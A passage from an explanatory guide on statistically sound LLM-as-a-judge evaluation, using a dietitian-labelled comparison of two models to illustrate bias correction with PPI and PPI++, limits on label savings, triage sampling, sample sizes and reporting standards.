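When a model graded another model's project three times, its marks typically differed by about four points, so random variation can't explain gaps of 40. The strongest models are also unlikely to have simply been worse at grading. Of the seven models, Opus gave marks that correlated most closely with the teaching assistants' marks, so it put the projects in a fairly similar order while marking them much lower. Opus and GPT-6 Sol were also the best of the seven at doing the assignment.

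The teaching assistants probably marked by what they expected of students, some of whom had never written code before the course. The models had the rubric and may have applied it literally. They also had no record of whether the students' code ran, which could have lowered the marks they gave. The study can't show which marks were fairer, because nobody marked the projects a third time.

Haiku came closest to the teaching assistants' average mark, but it was the worst at ranking the projects and gave full marks to the one with invented data. A judge can therefore match the experts' average without recognising good work. The company should check how well the judge's marks correlate with the experts' and whether it catches planted errors before checking its strictness. If the judge is equally strict with F and B, the comparison between them may still be sound.

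#### When the human answer is wrong

Experts can also get the reference answer wrong. Hisada and colleagues found faults in HealthBench's original rubrics, and a judge that follows a faulty rubric will mark down a good answer.

A few errors in the reference answers make a large difference to a very accurate model's score. Suppose a physics test has 50 calculations, the experts' solutions to three of them are wrong, and a model gets 49 right. It could score only 46, and three of its four apparent mistakes would be the experts'. The same three errors would hardly matter for a model that gets half the questions wrong. Experts therefore need to recheck their reference answers more carefully as models improve, starting with the questions that the strongest models seem to get wrong.

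Physicists can settle such a dispute by repeating the calculation. Dietitians can check a sodium limit or a drug interaction in a similar way, but no calculation shows which of two sound answers is clearer, and dietitians may not be the best judges of clarity. The experts in Szymanski and colleagues' study preferred short answers because they thought clients would understand them better, while GPT-4, which tended to choose more detailed answers, agreed more often with lay raters. Those raters only said which answer was better overall, so the study doesn't show which one they would have understood better.

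## Dividing the work between experts and automatic judges

An automatic judge that often disagrees with dietitians can still be useful, because the company can measure its errors on a few hundred questions and correct for them across thousands. The usual method is prediction-powered inference (PPI), introduced in 2023. The judge compares the answers to a large set of questions, dietitians judge a random sample of questions from the same source, and the company uses that sample to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it from the overall result.

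### Subtracting the judge's bias

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, apply the method to win rates. In words, their formula is

corrected win rate = judge's win rate on the unlabelled questions − (judge's win rate on the labelled questions − experts' win rate on the labelled questions)

A question is labelled if an expert has given a verdict on it. Suppose that one dietitian judges each of the company's 200 questions and has to choose F or B, with no ties. The judge compares the same answers:

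| | Judge prefers F | Judge prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert prefers F | 83 | 26 | 109 |
| Expert prefers B | 39 | 52 | 91 |
| Total | 122 | 78 | 200 |

The judge chose F on 61% of these questions and the experts chose it on 54.5%, so the judge's measured bias is 6.5 percentage points in F's favour. On 2,000 further questions, the judge chose F on 60%. Without a correction, the confidence interval would run from about 58% to 62%, and F would look clearly better than B. Subtracting the bias gives a corrected win rate of 60 − 6.5 = 53.5%.

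Its standard error combines the uncertainty in the judge's win rate with the uncertainty in the measured bias:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 2,000 + 0.321 / 200) = 0.042

Here 0.321 is the variance of the difference between the two verdicts, calculated as 65/200 − 0.065². The estimate from the experts' verdicts alone has a standard error of √(0.545 × 0.455 / 200) = 0.035. Adding 2,000 automatic verdicts therefore made the estimate less precise, raising its standard error from 3.5 to 4.2 points.

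The judge and the experts disagreed on 65 of the 200 questions, which makes the bias hard to measure. When both models win about half the time, the simple correction helps only if the judge agrees with the experts on more than about 75% of questions, and this judge agreed on 67.5%.

The company can't avoid the problem by adding all the verdicts together, because the judge's verdicts outnumber the experts' ten to one and would dominate the total. F would win 1,309 of the 2,200 verdicts, or 59.5%.

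The correction works only if the labelled questions are a random sample of the whole set. If the dietitians choose the questions they find interesting, the judge's bias on those may differ from its bias on the rest. The company must also use the same judge, prompt and models throughout. Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that changing the prompt after looking at labelled questions, even informally, makes the judge's error seem smaller than it is.

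### Giving the judge less weight

A refinement called PPI++ lets the company rely on the judge only as much as its accuracy justifies:

win rate = experts' win rate + λ × (judge's win rate on the unlabelled questions − judge's win rate on the labelled questions)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best value depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts', which is 0.34 here. The best λ is about 0.32, so the estimate is 54.5 + 0.32 × (60 − 61) = 54.2%, with a standard error of 3.3 points.

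That is slightly better than using the experts alone. Arawjo expresses the gain as the number of expert labels that would give the same precision without a judge:

effective labels = *n* / [1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*)]

where *n* is the number of labelled questions and *N* is the total number. With 200 labels and 2,200 questions, the result is about 223. Even with an unlimited number of automatic verdicts, it would be only 200 / (1 − 0.1155) = 226. The table shows how quickly the gain grows with a better judge. All rows except the first assume that the judge and the experts each choose F half the time.

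| Agreement with experts | ρ² | Most that 200 labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 67.5% (the example) | 0.12 | 226 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 238 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 313 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 556 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 1,053 |

In simulations, Arawjo found that a judge was worth using when ρ² was at least 0.4, where it made each expert label worth about 1.6 labels on average, but not when ρ² was below 0.2. By these thresholds, the company should drop or improve the judge in the example. In a 2024 study by Szymanski and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with dietitians 64% of the time, which would give a ρ² of only about 0.08 if verdicts were balanced.

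High agreement between the judge and people doesn't make it safe to skip the correction. Arawjo simulated comparisons in which there was no real difference and counted how often a test on uncorrected judge scores found one. The rate should have been 5%. In one case with yes-or-no verdicts, it was about 37%, even though kappa between the judge and people was 0.81. For scores on a scale, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A judge with little random error but a small, steady bias produces a narrow interval around the wrong value, and adding questions narrows it further.

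### The limit on savings

Better statistics can't rescue a weak judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that for yes-or-no verdicts and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method can make a label worth more than 1 / (1 − ρ²). They then showed that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when both of these conditions hold:

- the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time;
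- that agreement is no higher than the tested model's own score, such as the share of its answers that are correct.

Under these conditions, automatic verdicts can at most make 200 expert labels as informative as 400, however many verdicts the company collects. Dorner and colleagues were considering new models, which may be better than any available judge.

The limit matters most when failures are rare. Suppose 95% of F's answers are accurate, and a judge agrees with the dietitians on 90% of answers. Even if the judge catches every inaccurate answer, out of every 100 answers it rejects 5 inaccurate ones and 10 accurate ones, so two-thirds of its rejections are wrong. The 200 labels would then be worth at most about 285.

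The factor-of-two limit does not apply to the win rate in the example, because the judge's agreement of 67.5% is higher than F's score of 54.5%. The gain is only 13% because the judge's correlation is low. For two evenly matched models, a judge with 90% agreement could more than double the value of the labels without contradicting the proof.

A judge weaker than the models it marks can also rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model X gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model Y gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. If the judge marks them by its own answers, it counts X's 5 extra correct answers and Y's 15 as mistakes. It gives X 95 and Y 85, but their true scores are 85 and 95.

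Dorner and colleagues found that on a multiple-choice exam and MT-Bench, the possible savings were nearly always below a factor of two, even with some judges stronger than the tested model. The savings grew when judges gave probabilities instead of plain verdicts, but stayed below a factor of two when the tested model was stronger than the judge.

Later work has mostly refined this result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a sufficiently accurate judge can give a more precise estimate than human verdicts alone. This is compatible with the proof, which limits the savings but does not rule them out. The proof also assumes that the company chooses in advance which questions to label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes newer methods that choose labels based on earlier results.

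The most useful exception in the original paper is a judge that makes only half as many mistakes as the tested model, which raises the limit from two to four. A judge can be this accurate when checking an answer is easier than writing it, for example because it has been given the correct potassium limit. The Mayo Clinic judge described earlier had approved guidance and detailed rules, and its verdicts on correctness correlated with the physicians' at about 0.84. By the same formula, each physician's verdict could be worth more than three verdicts used without the judge. Giving the judge better reference material may therefore save more expert time than giving it more questions.

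### Why a new version of F needs new labels

Another way to correct a judge uses its error rates. In the example, the judge agreed with the experts on 76% of the questions where they preferred F and 57% of those where they preferred B. The corrected win rate is

(0.60 + 0.57 − 1) / (0.76 + 0.57 − 1) = 51.5%

The standard error is about 10 points, because dividing by 0.33 triples any error in the numerator. Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples this method is always less precise than PPI. The company could still save money by measuring the error rates once and reusing them for later versions of F, but only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on every version.

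*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models on biology questions with known answers. Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. A third model, Mistral Large, marked both. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead.

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
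| Error rates shared between the models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++ with separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error much worse. Mistral Large could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but it did better with Qwen's, so one set of error rates could not fit both models. PPI++ found the right winner but overstated the lead, and its confidence interval did not contain the true value. Fiedler recommends treating every estimate with caution when a judge is this poor.

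So dietitians have to label some answers from each new version of F before the company can correct the judge's win rate for that version.

### Daily development and release

Developers may produce several versions of F a week, far too many for dietitians to assess. The developers can use the judge to compare versions on a fixed set of questions and discard the clearly worse versions. A constant bias in the judge does little harm because it affects every version equally. But the bias may change if, for example, a new version writes longer answers, so a small improvement in the judge's verdicts doesn't show that dietitians would also find the new version better.

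Using the judge repeatedly also favours versions that benefit from its mistakes. If the developers try 20 versions and keep the one with the highest score, that version may give the best answers or the answers the judge overrates most. Before release, the company should therefore have dietitians compare the chosen version with B on questions that nobody used in development.

Arnal and colleagues point out that expert panels are hard to bring back for each new model because an organisation loses access to the original experts. New experts might mark differently, so the company should have them judge some of the old pairs too. This would show whether a change in the win rate came from F or from the panel.

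### Sending difficult cases to experts

Another approach is triage, in which the automatic judge handles routine questions and experts review those it may misjudge. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) recommends human evaluators for critical or ambiguous cases. For the company, those are questions on which two automatic judges disagree or where an answer might harm a client.

Triage can put expert time where it is most useful, but it creates a biased sample. Suppose two automatic judges compare 2,000 pairs of answers and disagree on the winner in 400, and the company counts each disagreement as half a win for each model. The last column shows the verdicts the dietitians would have given if they had judged every pair.

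| Questions | Judges' win rate for F | Experts' win rate for F |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 on which the judges agree | 62.5% | 55.0% |
| 400 on which they disagree | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| All 2,000 | 60.0% | 54.5% |

If dietitians settle only the 400 disputed questions, the estimate of F's overall win rate becomes 0.8 × 62.5 + 0.2 × 52.5 = 60.5%. If the company instead treats these 400 as a random sample and applies PPI, it gets 60 − (50 − 52.5) = 62.5%. Both results are further from the true 54.5% than the uncorrected 60%, because most of the judges' bias was on questions where they agreed.

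The remedy is to draw a random sample from each group, correct each group separately and weight the results by group size. Here that gives 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 52.5 = 54.5%, apart from sampling error. The dietitians can still label a larger share of the disputed questions, as long as the company accounts for this in the weights.

Automatic judges can make many of the same mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a comparison in which three low-priced judges repeated nearly all of the most confident errors of a fourth judge, JEV.

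A judge's stated confidence can also mislead. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) asked a model to predict the results of rolling 500 weighted three-sided dice from written descriptions. When a description gave no information, the model's average confidence was 91 out of 100. When a description revealed almost everything, the model's predictions were nearly perfect, but its average confidence was 15. Sending the least confident predictions for checking did no better than choosing predictions at random.

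Lail also separates two sources of uncertainty. The judge may have too little information to predict the experts' answers, or the experts may disagree with each other. More labels reduce only the first kind. In a test with 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, choosing items by the estimated amount of the first kind removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. Choosing the items with the fewest human labels worked about as well, but that rule can't help the company choose among questions that have no labels yet.

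#### Looking for harmful answers

Suppose the judge flags 150 of F's 2,000 answers as possibly harmful, and dietitians read all 150 and confirm that 60 are harmful. At least 3% of the 2,000 answers are therefore harmful. To estimate how many harmful answers the judge missed, the dietitians also read a random 185 of the other 1,850 answers and find 2 that are harmful.

The sample contains a tenth of the unflagged answers, so the 2 harmful ones found in it suggest about 20 among all the unflagged answers. That would bring the total to about 80, or 4%. This estimate is very uncertain. Finding 2 in 185 is compatible with up to about 70 among the 1,850, so the true rate could be as high as 6.5%. Without the second sample, the company would know only about the harmful answers that the judge had flagged.

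### How many expert labels to collect

The number of expert verdicts needed depends on the decision and the automatic judge's quality. With forced choices, detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% power takes about 776 expert verdicts, each on a different question. Adding unlimited verdicts from the judge in the example would reduce that to about 686, and a judge with 90% agreement would reduce it to about 280. At $12.50 per expert verdict, the first judge would save about $1,100 and the second about $6,200.

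Advice on the minimum number of labels varies. Arawjo recommends at least 30 per condition and does not calculate a correction with fewer than 15. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) used at least 200 because its methods became unstable below that, but it estimated regression coefficients, which is harder than estimating an average. Thirty labels may be enough to calculate a correction, but they are far too few to settle a comparison between similar models.

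A small check against human experts can leave an automatic judge's accuracy very uncertain. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) estimates the economic value of AI work on 220 GDPval tasks, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to decide whether each piece of work matched or beat a human expert's. Its decisions agreed with human experts' decisions on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 71.9%. The 95% interval runs from roughly 55% to 84%, so the judge might be only slightly better than a coin toss or good enough to be quite useful. The comparisons also involved only one of the study's five models.

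The table shows how the interval narrows for a judge with about 72% agreement.

| Comparisons checked | 95% interval for agreement |
|---|---|
| 32 | 55% to 84% |
| 100 | 63% to 80% |
| 200 | 65% to 78% |
| 500 | 68% to 76% |

The direction of the errors is even harder to measure. In the dietetics example, with 200 labels, the judge's bias could still be anywhere from about 1 point against F to 14 points in its favour. With 32 labels and the same rate of disagreement, the margin of error would be about 20 points either way.

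### What a report should state

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, list 45 questions for people who use automatic judges, covering matters such as who paid for the evaluation and what harm a wrong result could cause. Arawjo and Fiedler offer shorter checklists that concentrate on the statistics. For a comparison like the one between F and B, a reader needs at least the following:

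1. **The experts' result by itself**, with the number of wins, losses and ties, the rule for counting ties and an interval.
2. **The judge's result before and after correction**, with the name of the method and the sources of uncertainty that the interval covers.
3. **How the company chose the questions for experts**, including any that it selected because they looked difficult or dangerous.
4. **A table of the judge's verdicts against the experts'** for each pair of models, so that readers can work out the agreement, the bias and the correlation themselves.
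5. **The judge's exact version, prompt and settings**, how many alternatives the company tried, and which questions it used to choose between them.
6. **Who the experts were**, who paid them, how often they agreed with each other and how the company combined their verdicts.
7. **The rate of harmful answers**, with the number that experts read and the number that only the judge checked.

In the dietetics example, the main result would fit in a short paragraph:

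Dietitians preferred F to B on 109 of 200 randomly chosen questions (54.5%, 95% interval 47.6% to 61.4%). The automatic judge preferred F on 60% of 2,000 further questions, but on the first 200 it chose F 6.5 points more often than the dietitians did. Combining both sets of verdicts with PPI++ gives 54.2% (47.7% to 60.7%). These results do not establish that F is better than B.
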